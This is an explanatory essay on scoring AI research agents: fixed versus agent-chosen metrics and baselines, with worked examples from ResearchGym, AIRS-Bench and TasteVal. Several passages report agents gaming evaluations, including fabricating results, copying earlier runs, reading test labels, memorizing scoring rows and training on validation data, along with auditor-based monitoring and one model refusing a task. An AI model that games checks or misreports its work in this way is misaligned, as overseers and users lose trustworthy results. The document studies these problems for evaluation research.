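# Should AI research agents be graded on their choice of metrics and baselines, or should these be fixed in advance?

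## How research by AI agents is scored, and who chooses the metric and the baseline

An AI research agent is a program, built around a large language model, that does research with little human help. It reads earlier work, proposes an idea, writes and runs code to test it, and reports the results. Much of the work so far concerns machine learning itself, where an experiment needs only code, data and computing time.

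Scoring an AI agent's research requires someone to choose what to measure (the metric) and what to compare the result with (the baseline). The people who run the test can make both choices before the agent starts, or they can leave them to the agent, in which case somebody has to judge whether it chose well. Eight cases cover the range between these two policies: a benchmark with metrics from published papers; another that fixes the score but leaves the experiments free; an agent at work on a book recommender; a controlled test of how agents pick benchmarks and metrics; the written rules by which people judge such choices in human research; grading by rubric or expert opinion; a study in which agents set their own tests of success; and one in which researchers with unpublished papers graded an agent's attempt at the same question.

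### What an agent hands in

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, describe an agent that tries to produce an artifact that scores highly on a task-specific evaluation function. The artifact could be the weights of a trained model, a piece of optimised code or the answer to a question. They worked with AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning tasks from published papers. For each task, the agent gets training data, a set of test inputs and 24 hours on one graphics processor. It writes code that trains a model, then submits a file of predictions for the test inputs. The evaluators compare these predictions with the true answers, which the agent never sees, and place the result on a scale where 0 is the worst score that any agent reached and 1 is the best public result when the benchmark came out. The agent does not choose the metric or either end of the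 scale.

Other tests ask for work much closer to what a scientist produces. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave agents a scientific paper with its code and data, plus a direction for follow-up work from a scientist in the field. They asked for a new paper, its code and the logs of the runs. About half of the 15 directions involve finding something out, such as where a method breaks down or how much hardware noise an algorithm can tolerate, rather than improving a number. These have "no single metric to optimize", and the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question before running one.

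### Two examples with numbers

A *metric* is the quantity an evaluator uses to score a result, such as the percentage of correct answers. A *baseline* is the existing method or reference result that the evaluator compares a new one with. A *benchmark* is a dataset or set of tasks, with a scoring procedure, for comparing methods or agents. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adds the *phenomenon*, which is what the task and metric are meant to measure. Its example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one.

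The choice of metric can reverse a result. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a tumour, and two methods for detecting the tumours. Method A labels every scan healthy. Method B flags 100 scans, of which 40 show a tumour and 60 are false alarms.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours found, of 50 | 0 | 40 |
| False alarms | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
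| Precision | undefined | 40% |
| F1 | 0 | about 0.53 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right. Method A gets 950 right and Method B gets 930 (40 tumours and 890 healthy scans), so Method A wins on accuracy. Recall is the share of real tumours that a method finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which for Method B is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.53. Method A raises no alarms, so its precision is zero divided by zero, and its F1 is 0 by the usual convention. Method B therefore wins easily on F1. Google's online guide to these metrics advises against using accuracy for such imbalanced data, because when only 1% of cases are positive, a model that always answers no is 99% accurate but useless.

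Which metric is better depends on how bad a missed tumour is compared with a false alarm. Accuracy treats the two as equally bad. Method A misses 50 tumours, while Method B misses 10 and raises 60 false alarms. Method B therefore does less harm if 40 missed tumours are worse than 60 false alarms, or one missed tumour is worse than one and a half false alarms. Most doctors would agree that it is, but this is a judgment about medical care, and whoever picks the metric makes it, knowingly or not.

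The baseline matters as much as the metric. For example, a new method classifies 82% of cases correctly, and its author reports a gain of 22 points over an older method that gets 60%. But the author ran the older method carelessly, with default settings. A colleague tunes it, which means searching for the settings under which it works best, and it gets 80%. The gain is now only 2 points, even though the new method hasn't changed and the numbers in both reports are correct.

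Much the same happened with optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. The standard one is AdamW, and a series of papers claimed that their replacements trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, took a training recipe that several of those papers had used for AdamW and changed only the learning rate, which made AdamW up to twice as fast for a small model. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times for the largest models in the study. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) found the same pattern for diffusion models, and attributes much of a typical reported gain to "the baseline's tuning deficit". Such a deficit can arise without cheating, because people tune their own method more carefully than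 the one they hope to beat. For this reason *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, asks for comparable tuning budgets on both sides and lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline should get right. A grader who doesn't know how AdamW should be tuned could read the original papers closely and still miss the weak baseline.

### Gaming, validity and reliability

*Gaming* means raising a score without improving what the score should measure. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports twelve runs of coding agents on the same problem, with data from Quran recitation and a metric that stayed fixed throughout. One frontier agent kept its solution general even where this lowered its score. Another pushed its score as high as it could by any available means, including memorizing the rows that determined the score. Each agent was consistent across all its runs.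 The fixed metric did not prevent this gaming. Keeping the test data out of the agent's reach, as in AIRS-Bench, would have helped.

A score can mislead even when no one games it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is taken to measure, and *reliability* is the degree to which repeated gradings of the same work agree. Grading a doctoral thesis by its page count would be reliable but have almost no validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, which can reproduce a score exactly while missing much of the ability they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks, and only 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

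Expert judgment, by contrast, tends to be inconsistent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite two experiments, from 2014 and 2021, in which separate committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

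*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) asks whether an evaluation covers the full scope of an ability or "only an easily measurable subset". For research agents, this is the most pressing question about validity. If choosing a metric and a baseline is part of doing research, a test that makes those choices for the agent leaves part of research out.

### Four ways to divide the choice

Under *fixed scoring*, the evaluator sets the metric and the baseline before the agent starts, and the agent chooses only its method. AIRS-Bench works this way. Once someone has built the test, a script can grade a result in a few minutes.

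An evaluator can instead give the agent a list of datasets, metrics and perhaps baselines, and let it choose which to report. The evaluator can then run the options the agent left out and check whether it chose the ones that made its results look best. The agent does not have to come up with a measure that isn't on the list.

*Registration* lets the agent devise its own test, but the agent must write down the hypothesis, the statistic and the threshold for success before running the experiment, so it cannot change them after seeing the result. It can still choose a test that is too easy. In the example above, an agent that registers "beats the older method" and uses the careless 60% version as its baseline will pass its test but show very little.

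In the least restricted approach, the agent chooses its own metrics and baselines, and a judge grades the whole work. The judge may be a human expert or a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's work, often using a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Lee and colleagues came fairly close to this approach. Their scientists set the direction of the work and the conditions for success, held some of the set-up constant so that results stayed comparable with the original paper, and left the rest to the agent. None of the 135 submissions, from nine agents, met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. A judge therefore has to check that the results are real before assessing whether the agent measured the right thing.

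### The case for fixing the metric and the baseline

When two agents report different metrics against different baselines, nobody can rank their results. Machine learning developed around shared benchmarks, which avoid this problem. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" of the field that a new algorithm is justified largely by beating the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark.

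Some evidence suggests that the rule works even when the benchmark is crude. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a comparison of how image classifiers rank on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, and on the much larger ImageNet. The two rankings largely agreed, although the accuracies did not carry over. The ranking also held on ImageNot, which its makers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. So an evaluator may be able to learn which method is better from a somewhat arbitrary test. It is unclear how far this extends to research agents, since, according to the same essay, rankings across many tasks at once, the usual way of comparing language models, are far less stable.

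Scoring methods also differ in how much work they require. Kirgis and colleagues, who argue for open-ended tests, grant that automatic scoring is "objective, repeatable, and cheap to scale". Lee and colleagues, who used rubrics with a model judge, needed about 63 hours to grade their 135 submissions, a little under half an hour each. But ten scientists first had to propose the research directions and correct draft task descriptions and rubrics, and each new direction requires a scientist again.

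One argument for fixing metrics and baselines in advance is that an agent that chooses them after seeing the results can make a method look better than it is. Suppose a new method is no better than its baseline, but has a 5% probability of looking convincingly better by chance on any one metric. If the agent can choose among ten independent metrics, the probability of finding at least one convincing win is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real metrics overlap, which lowers the figure, but a choice of datasets and baselines raises it again. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) calls the selective reporting of flattering metrics "metric misuse". An agent can do this without intending to deceive, just by keeping the results that look good. Fixed scoring prevents this entirely, but it doesn't stop an agent from memorizing the test.

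### The case for grading the choice

The opposing argument is that under fixed scoring, the hard part of the research is done before the agent starts. Some scientists hold that the core of research is *problem formulation*, which means turning a vague question into one that a particular experiment, metric and comparison can answer, and that the rest is comparatively routine.

A much-cited source for the claim is Hamming's talk *You and Your Research* (1986), given long before there were AI agents to test. Hamming asked why so few scientists make significant contributions. Drawing on thirty years at Bell Laboratories, he answered that most of them spend their time on problems they don't believe are important. He considered a problem important only if there was a reasonable way to attack it, so time travel and antigravity did not qualify at Bell Laboratories, although either would have made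 anyone's fortune. He thought a large part of what set great scientists apart was the ability to see that a question matters and that they can make progress on it.

In one of his stories, he had a military calculation to do on an early digital computer, and a crude method of integration was already giving him the answer. Then he realized that the real problem was to show, beyond question, that a digital machine could beat analog computers at their own kind of problem. He reworked the method and built a theory for it. The numbers came out the same as before, but the method entered the literature under his name. "By changing the problem slightly, I did important work rather than trivial work", he told his audience. In effect, he had changed the baseline. An evaluator who scored only the answer would have given both versions the same mark.

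This is one man's testimony about work of Nobel Prize quality, drawn mainly from colleagues, biographies and his own career. It does not establish that formulation is the scarce skill in ordinary machine-learning research, but some recent work points the same way. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that no agent can derive a judgment about research direction from the metric it is optimising, and that a loop with nothing else to guide it tends to settle into small refinements of its current best configuration. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, cites Hamming for *research taste*, the ability to tell, before any results are in, which problems and experiments deserve the effort. Kanke also points to a risk assessment of four frontier AI laboratories by the evaluation group METR, which found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas. If laboratories delegate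 experiments but still set the agenda themselves, a test that leaves out that decision does not measure what they would need to know before delegating it.

One objection to grading agents on their choice of metrics and baselines is that somebody has to do the grading. Human reviewers disagree as often as the NeurIPS committees did, and the Max Planck essay notes that model judges are biased in their own favour. Defenders of fixed scoring can add that fixed scores may track how well agents formulate problems without measuring it directly. If the agents with the best fixed scores also pose the best problems, evaluators could use those scores instead of grading the agents' choices. This is plausible, but testing it would require grading the choices of at least some agents, with graders who agree well enough for the comparison to be meaningful.

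## ResearchGym: metrics taken in advance from published papers

The easiest way to fix a metric and a baseline in advance is to take both from a published paper. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) did this with five papers from leading 2025 conferences. They removed each paper's proposed method, kept the data, baselines and scoring code, and asked agents to find their own method for beating the baselines on the paper's metrics.

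### From 1,387 papers to five tasks

The researchers started with 1,387 papers that four conferences had selected for talks or special mention. The language model GPT-5 read each paper and recorded details such as whether the code was public, how much memory the experiments needed and whether the evaluation was objective. The researchers used these details to narrow the list to 90 papers, then chose five by hand. They wanted experiments that would run on a single graphics processor within about a day, and papers recent enough not to be in the models' training data.

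Garikaparthi and colleagues deliberately filtered out surveys, proofs and analyses, because judging such work often takes experts and is hard to scale. Fixed scoring therefore narrowed the range of questions before any agent started work. The same filters would probably have removed about half of the research directions that Lee and colleagues collected from scientists, the ones that aim to find something out.

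The agent gets a working code repository with the datasets, baseline methods and scoring scripts, a description of the goal, and a table of the baselines' scores with a blank row for its own method. Each task has several sub-tasks (39 across all tasks), which usually repeat the test on another dataset or under other conditions. The agent should attempt the primary sub-task first. It may search the web and the research literature, but ResearchGym blocks 160 addresses where the agent might find the original paper or its code. To check that the stripped-down repositories still worked, the researchers put each paper's method back in and got scores close to the published ones.

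A script computes the paper's metrics, with no human or model judge. The agent can run this script any number of times, which helps it notice mistakes but also lets it tune its method to the test. In AIRS-Bench, the agent never sees its test score.

The agent still chooses the method, the experiments and their order, and how to divide its time. It gets no credit for pointing out that a metric is misleading or that the paper left out a stronger baseline. In practice, the agents used only some of their freedom. In one task, a model has to learn new classes of image without forgetting the old ones. More than 20 runs all produced variations on the same method, which adds small trainable parts called LoRA adapters to a fixed model, with a penalty for changing whatever mattered for earlier classes. Garikaparthi and colleagues suggest that the baselines in the supplied code often steered agents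 towards one approach. Here the task description probably did too, since it includes a hint to use LoRA-based techniques. So an evaluator who supplies a baseline may also be suggesting a method.

### One win in fifteen runs

The main agent, built on GPT-5, ran three times on each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the strongest baseline on the primary sub-task in one of 15 runs, and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The table shows its best run on each primary sub-task, with one or two of the paper's metrics.

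| Task | Metric | Baseline | Agent's best run | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new image classes | Accuracy | 86.75 | 80.42 | 88.01 |
| Splitting materials-science text into units | Macro-F1 | 84.40 | 41.85 | 85.35 |
| Matching images and captions | Image-to-text recall | 60.65 | 58.95 | 63.35 |
| | Text-to-image recall | 69.9 | 70.0 | 70.3 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | CPD (A) | 0.448 | 0.589 | 0.463 |
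| | CPD (Z) | 0.573 | 0.525 | 0.602 |
| Reusing past experience in reinforcement learning | Average return | 3,395 | 1,407 | 4,102 |

The win came on the time-series task. CPD measures how much a model's prediction changes when the data points that an explanation ranks as important are removed, and the paper used two versions of it. The agent beat both the baseline and the published method on CPD (A) but fell short of both on CPD (Z). It won because ResearchGym averages the two. On the task of matching images and captions, the agent edged past the baseline on text-to-image recall but lost on the average. Across the same 15 runs, it would have had two wins if ResearchGym had counted only CPD (A) and text-to-image recall for these two tasks, and none if it had counted only CPD (Z) and image-to-text recall.

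Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested whether the agent lacked ideas or the ability to carry them out. They gave it a short description of the main idea behind each withheld method, and it still did not beat the baseline on any primary sub-task. On the reinforcement-learning task, for example, it understood the idea and wrote a sensible plan, but its data generator never produced any data. This counts against the view that choosing what to try is the scarce skill, at least for an agent of that generation.

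Later agents execute much better. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) reported in February that agents beat the best published result on four of its 20 tasks. A month later, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reported an agent that did so on 11, although an audit described below reduced this number.

### How the scale depends on the baseline

To average over tasks with different metrics, an evaluator has to put the results on a common scale, and the baseline matters here too. ResearchGym divides the agent's score by the published method's score. Suppose the baseline gets 0.80, the published method 0.85 and the agent 0.82. The ratio is 0.82 / 0.85, or about 0.96, which looks close to success. But an agent that just resubmitted the baseline would get 0.80 / 0.85, or about 0.94. If the evaluator instead sets the baseline at 0 and the published method at 1, the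 agent gets (0.82 − 0.80) / (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.4.

This is a problem for ResearchGym's averages. By its ratio, the supplied baselines would score between 0.83 and 0.99 on the five primary sub-tasks, averaging about 0.95. The GPT-5 agent averaged 0.39 over all its runs and 0.76 over its best run on each task, so it would have scored much higher by submitting the baselines unchanged. Garikaparthi and colleagues point out that many scores above 0.9 are still below the baseline, and they report the share of runs that beat it separately.

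AIRS-Bench uses a rescaling, but it transforms the scores first. Foster and colleagues give the formula as

NS = (φ(s) − φ(s_worst)) / (φ(s_best) − φ(s_worst)), with φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − s_opt|

Here s is the agent's score, s_best the published best, s_opt the best score possible and s_worst the worst score any agent reached. Because of the logarithm, equal proportional cuts in the remaining error earn equal credit, so going from 0.80 to 0.90 counts as much as going from 0.90 to 0.95. In the example, if a perfect score is 1 and the worst agent got 0.80, φ is 0.699 for the worst agent, 0.745 for the agent being graded and 0.824 for the published method. The normalised score is then 0.046 / 0.125, or about 0.37.

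The choice of zero affects the score more than the logarithm does. The weakest agent's result sets the zero, and it may not be a sensible baseline. If the weakest agent had achieved only 0.50, the same result of 0.82 would have earned a score of 0.85, more than double what the agent received.

A third benchmark, *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), consists of 18 machine-learning tasks. It divides the gain over the baseline by the metric's range, from the worst possible value to the best, which gives 0.02 here.

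| Scale | Baseline (0.80) | Agent (0.82) | Published method (0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym: ratio | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Simple rescaling | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| AIRS-Bench, weakest agent at 0.80 | 0 | 0.37 | 1 |
| AIRS-Bench, weakest agent at 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 1 |
| FML-bench: gain over full range | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

On a single task, none of these scales puts a worse result above a better one, but they can rank agents differently when scores are averaged over several tasks. Suppose two tasks both have a baseline of 0.80, and the published best is 0.81 on the first and 0.90 on the second. Agent A gets 0.81 and 0.80, and Agent B gets 0.80 and 0.85. Simple rescaling puts A ahead, with an average of 0.50 to B's 0.25, while the ratio puts B ahead, with 0.97 to A's 0.94. In two of ResearchGym's five primary sub-tasks, the published method beats the baseline by only about one point, as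 in the first task of this example. The evaluator's choice of baseline and scale can therefore decide which agent comes first, even when everyone agrees on the metric.

### Cheating on a fixed metric

An agent can game the score even when the metric is fixed. Garikaparthi and colleagues had a second agent inspect the logs and code of their runs. It flagged 11 of 25 runs (44%) by a basic agent as suspicious, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 11 involved cheating. Across their experiments, agents copied results from earlier runs, made results up, or combined the best figures from two incompatible set-ups and presented them as one method. The 25 runs include incomplete ones, so 44% is not the cheating rate behind the published scores. But it is still high for a benchmark whose designers chose objective scoring partly because agents can game model judges.

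Hambardzumyan and colleagues found something similar when they audited AIRA2's wins on AIRS-Bench. They read the code behind all 11 results that beat the published best, and found six clean and five doubtful. The problems ranged from direct access to the test labels to the milder one of using a model already trained on closely related data. Every winning solution in language or code had at least one potential problem. The clean wins came from tasks where the agent had to train a model from scratch, such as predicting the properties of molecules. Nobody had told the agent to cheat, but anyone relying on the automatic scores alone would have counted 11 legitimate wins instead of six.

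Some models seem to take such shortcuts more often than others. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier models three attempts at each of 36 tasks and reviewed each model's best attempt on each task. A language model classified 16 of these 252 solutions as exploiting a shortcut in the evaluation. Eight of the 16 were among GPT-5.5's 36 solutions, and the rest were among the other six models' 216. If such differences are common, a ranking by fixed scores could partly reflect how often each model takes shortcuts, unless someone audits the runs. An agent can also inflate a flawed metric without breaking any rule, as one did with Amazon's book recommender.

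Even when the evaluator fixes the final test, the agent often chooses how to check its work along the way. In one experiment, an agent did better when the evaluators controlled those checks too. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared two arrangements on 30 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. In the first, the agent chose which data to hold back for checking and reported its own scores during the search. Its results peaked early and then got worse. In the second, the evaluators fixed the held-back data, hid the labels and computed the scores themselves, and the results kept improving. With the second arrangement, the agent ranked 13.0 percentile points higher on the competition leaderboards after 24 hours, and 18.4 points higher after 72.

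The researchers attribute most of the difference to chance. When the held-back data kept changing, a lucky draw could make a poor solution look good, and the agent would then build on it. This is strong evidence for fixing the measurement procedure, but weaker evidence about whether agents would choose bad metrics, because the competition supplied the final metric in both arrangements.

### Adding measures of process

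Supporters of fixed scoring can answer the charge that it is too narrow by keeping the outcome measure fixed and also recording how the agent got there. Zou and colleagues ran six agents three times on each of the 18 tasks in FML-bench, for a total of 324 runs. Every agent used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and had 100 steps to improve a supplied baseline. The researchers computed twelve measures for each run besides the final score.

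| Aspect | Measures |
|---|---|
| Exploration | Spread of the code versions; greatest distance from the baseline; share of distinct solution families; effective number of directions explored |
| Generalization | Gap between the gains on validation data and test data |
| Reliability | Share of steps with a valid result |
| Efficiency | Average best-so-far gain; step of the first improvement; step of the best result; share of the gain from the second half |
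| Cost | Tokens used; hours taken |

For the exploration measures, a separate model turns each version of the code into a list of numbers, so that programs with a similar structure get similar lists. A version's distance from the baseline is the ordinary distance between its list and the baseline's. The effective number of directions is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where each λᵢ is the variance of the code versions along one principal direction. It equals 1 when all the variation lies along one line and 4 when the variation spreads equally over four directions.

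These measures can distinguish agents with nearly equal final scores. The two best agents had almost the same average gain, 0.193 and 0.192. One, the AI Scientist v2, searches a tree of alternatives in several stages and made its gains late. The other, Autoresearch, keeps any change that improves the result and made its gains early. Over all the runs, agents tended to finish higher if they improved early, moved far from the baseline and kept to a few directions. The number of different solution families and the amount of computing were not significantly associated with the final score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) adds a newer agent that scored above all six, but by margins that are small compared with the variation between repeated runs, so the final scores alone are weak evidence of which leading agent is best.

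Li and colleagues measured process on a larger scale, across all 756 runs by their seven models. Each task starts from a working but deliberately mediocre program or model, and a script scores the agent's improvements against an expert's solution. Li and colleagues divided the agent's work into three parts and scored each by fixed rules. *Solution framing* rewards reaching a high score early. *Execution* measures the degree to which the agent's changes run and give correct results, and *feedback control* measures how well it keeps its gains and recovers from setbacks.

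All the models scored well on execution (0.88 to 0.97) but much lower on solution framing (0.47 to 0.61). GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar final scores (0.663 and 0.652) and the same score for solution framing, but GPT-5.5 was better at execution and Gemini at feedback control. An engineer trying to improve either model would learn more from these separate scores than from its rank.

Li and colleagues conclude that current agents work "more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers". Their main evidence is the same review of 252 solutions that found the shortcuts. The researchers checked by hand every solution that the language model had labelled novel, and confirmed only three. In 111 cases the agent had added several known techniques to a standard approach. *NatureBench* (2026), which takes its tasks from papers in the Nature family of journals, reports a similar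 pattern. Agents matched the best published result in 32.2% of 900 runs, mostly by turning the scientific problem into a standard machine-learning one.

The conclusion is probably right about what these agents did, but the tests gave them little opportunity to do anything else, because the goal, the starting point and the measure of success were already set. An agent that optimises under those conditions is doing what the task asks. Li and colleagues accept that their findings about novelty may not extend to more open-ended scientific work.

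The process measures don't fill this gap either. Li and colleagues compute "solution framing", which sounds like problem formulation, from the best score so far on the fixed metric. An agent that spent its first hours finding out that the metric was misleading would get a lower mark for framing than one that never questioned it. FML-bench's measures have a related limitation, because Zou and colleagues judge which kinds of exploration are useful by whether they are associated with a higher final score. Efficiency measures, including the compute savings that TasteVal turns into a score, also treat the target as fixed. When Hamming reworked his calculation and got the same numbers, all of these measures would have counted the extra work as steps without improvement.

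## TasteVal: a fixed score with free choice of experiments

An agent that does badly on ResearchGym may have chosen the wrong experiment, or it may have chosen well and written code that didn't work. The final score doesn't distinguish the two. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is designed to isolate the choice of experiments. It fixes the metric and the baseline and leaves the coding to a separate agent, so the model under test only decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them.

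### A Researcher, a Coder and a hidden test score

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote TasteVal's eight tasks from scratch and have not released them, so that no model can learn the answers in training. The tasks include choosing pre-training data, fine-tuning existing models, modelling human preferences and making models robust to adversarial prompts.

In one published example task, which is not part of the benchmark, the agent gets about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages. It must choose which 500 million to train a small language model on, and in what order. The metric is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text, averaged over the nine languages with equal weight. Zulu makes up about 0.2% of the available text but counts for a ninth of the score. An agent that disagreed with this weighting would still have to optimise for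 it.

In each run, the model under test, called the Researcher, reads the instructions, looks at the training and validation data, and describes an experiment in words. A monitor rejects descriptions that are too vague or that dictate the code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on a single H100 graphics processor and reports the results without interpreting them. Another monitor checks that the report contains no test scores or research advice. The Researcher then uses the report to design the next experiment.

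A script scores every submission on both the validation and test data, but the Researcher sees only the validation score. The run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of wall-clock time. The result is the test score of the submission the Researcher has marked as official.

The Researcher still chooses some baselines. In a sample exchange on the language task, its opening experiment gives each language an equal share of the training data, with no filtering, to measure the effect of later selections. A poor baseline could mislead it for the rest of the run, so the choice can affect the final score even though nobody grades it directly.

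Separating the two roles might have put models at a disadvantage, since a Researcher can't inspect the code. Jaffe and Sherburn also let Opus 4.8 fill both roles. It scored about the same as when it directed the Coder, so there is little sign that separating the roles understates a model's ability.

The human baseline came from 24 people with research experience related to the tasks, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts directed the same Coder under the same budgets. They could spend 4 to 16 paid hours on the literature beforehand, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

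### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure experimental taste as compute efficiency. A model's *compute multiplier* compares how much GPU time the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs / GPU hours the model needs

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2. By this definition, the model has twice the expert's experimental taste.

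Two runs rarely end at the same score, so the comparison uses the final score of whichever run did worse. The better run's time is how long it took to first reach that score, and the worse run's time is its full 40 hours. OpenAI's o1, for example, has a multiplier of 0.07, so the expert matched its final result after an estimated 0.07 × 40 = 2.8 hours.

When runs stop improving early, this rule can turn a tiny difference in final score into a large difference in the multiplier. Suppose the expert reaches 0.900 after 15 hours and then stops improving, while the model also reaches 0.900 after 15 hours but ends at 0.901. The expert's run is the worse one, so it counts as 40 hours and the multiplier is 40 / 15, or about 2.7. If the model had stopped at 0.899, the multiplier would have been 15 / 40, or about 0.38. Jaffe and Sherburn average the results with a geometric mean, in which these two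 errors cancel, but with only eight tasks such jumps could still add a lot of noise.

The compute multiplier does avoid one problem with ResearchGym's averages, which is that they depend on how scores are scaled. The multiplier depends only on when one run reaches another's score, so any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves it unchanged.

The *performance multiplier* measures how good the final result is, regardless of compute, on a scale where a deliberately weak submission gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. A model that passes the expert's final score after 20 hours and ends at 1.5 on this scale has a compute multiplier of 2 and a performance multiplier of 1.5.

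Models far weaker or far stronger than the experts can't be measured against them, so Jaffe and Sherburn use three references (GPT-4, the experts and Opus 5.0) and compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date. They measure Opus 5.5 against Opus 5.0 and convert the result into human units, using models that can be measured against both Opus 5.0 and the experts. If such a model scores 0.9 against the experts and 0.6 against Opus 5.0, Opus 5.0 counts as 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times as efficient as the experts. A newer model that scores 1.5 against Opus 5.0 would get 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 in human units. The conversion adds some uncertainty, because the ratio between references varies up to ninefold across tasks.

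### One model clearly ahead of the experts

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs per task. The table shows a selection, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
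| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert attempt | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the standard set-up whose interval for compute lies entirely above 1. Its true advantage could be anywhere from slight to more than fourfold, mainly because results vary widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight tasks, but scoring all the models on the other seven barely changes its result (2.25).

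An auditor built on Opus 5.5 checked the transcripts and logs of every run for gaming. Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed each submission it flagged and discarded the confirmed violations, a third of which involved training on the validation data. The auditor flagged no official submissions from the top four models in the table. The highest rate for any model was 10%, far below the 44% that Garikaparthi and colleagues found among a basic agent's runs on ResearchGym.

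One likely reason is that the Researcher never handles the code or the test data. Jaffe and Sherburn also credit their prompts and task design. But they checked by hand only what the auditor had flagged, so any violation it missed would have stayed in the results, and the top-ranked model was its own auditor. In about half of the 16 Fable 5.1 runs they reviewed, Fable discussed how a grader might judge its submission, and it often chose the stricter reading when the rules were unclear. It might be less careful if it didn't expect anyone to check.

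### Two metrics, two rates of progress

Measured by the compute multiplier, progress accelerated sharply in December 2025. The frontier models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months before then and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). But the performance multiplier, calculated from the same runs, has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

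Jaffe and Sherburn chose the December date from the data rather than in advance. They tried a break at each model's release, fitted separate trends before and after it, and kept the date where two trends improved the fit most over a single trend. For the compute multiplier, this was the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. They then repeated the analysis with various changes, such as leaving out the two newest models or comparing every model directly with the experts. The typical estimate of the doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months.

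The two metrics can diverge because progress within a run slows down. An expert may make most of the gains in the first few hours and spend the rest of the budget on small improvements. The table gives an invented example that compares five successive models with one expert, whose final score is 1.

| Model's final score | Hours the expert took to reach it | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4 | 0.10 |
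| 0.60 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 40 | 1 |

The final score is also the performance multiplier here. Going from 0.40 to 0.60 raises the performance multiplier by half but the compute multiplier by only a quarter. Going from 0.90 to 1.00 raises the performance multiplier by about a ninth but doubles the compute multiplier. If models improve steadily, their compute multiplier can therefore grow faster as they approach the expert's level.

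The real results fit this pattern. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about tenfold and the performance multiplier about threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose another eightfold, but the performance multiplier rose by only 63%. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from the shape of the score curves.

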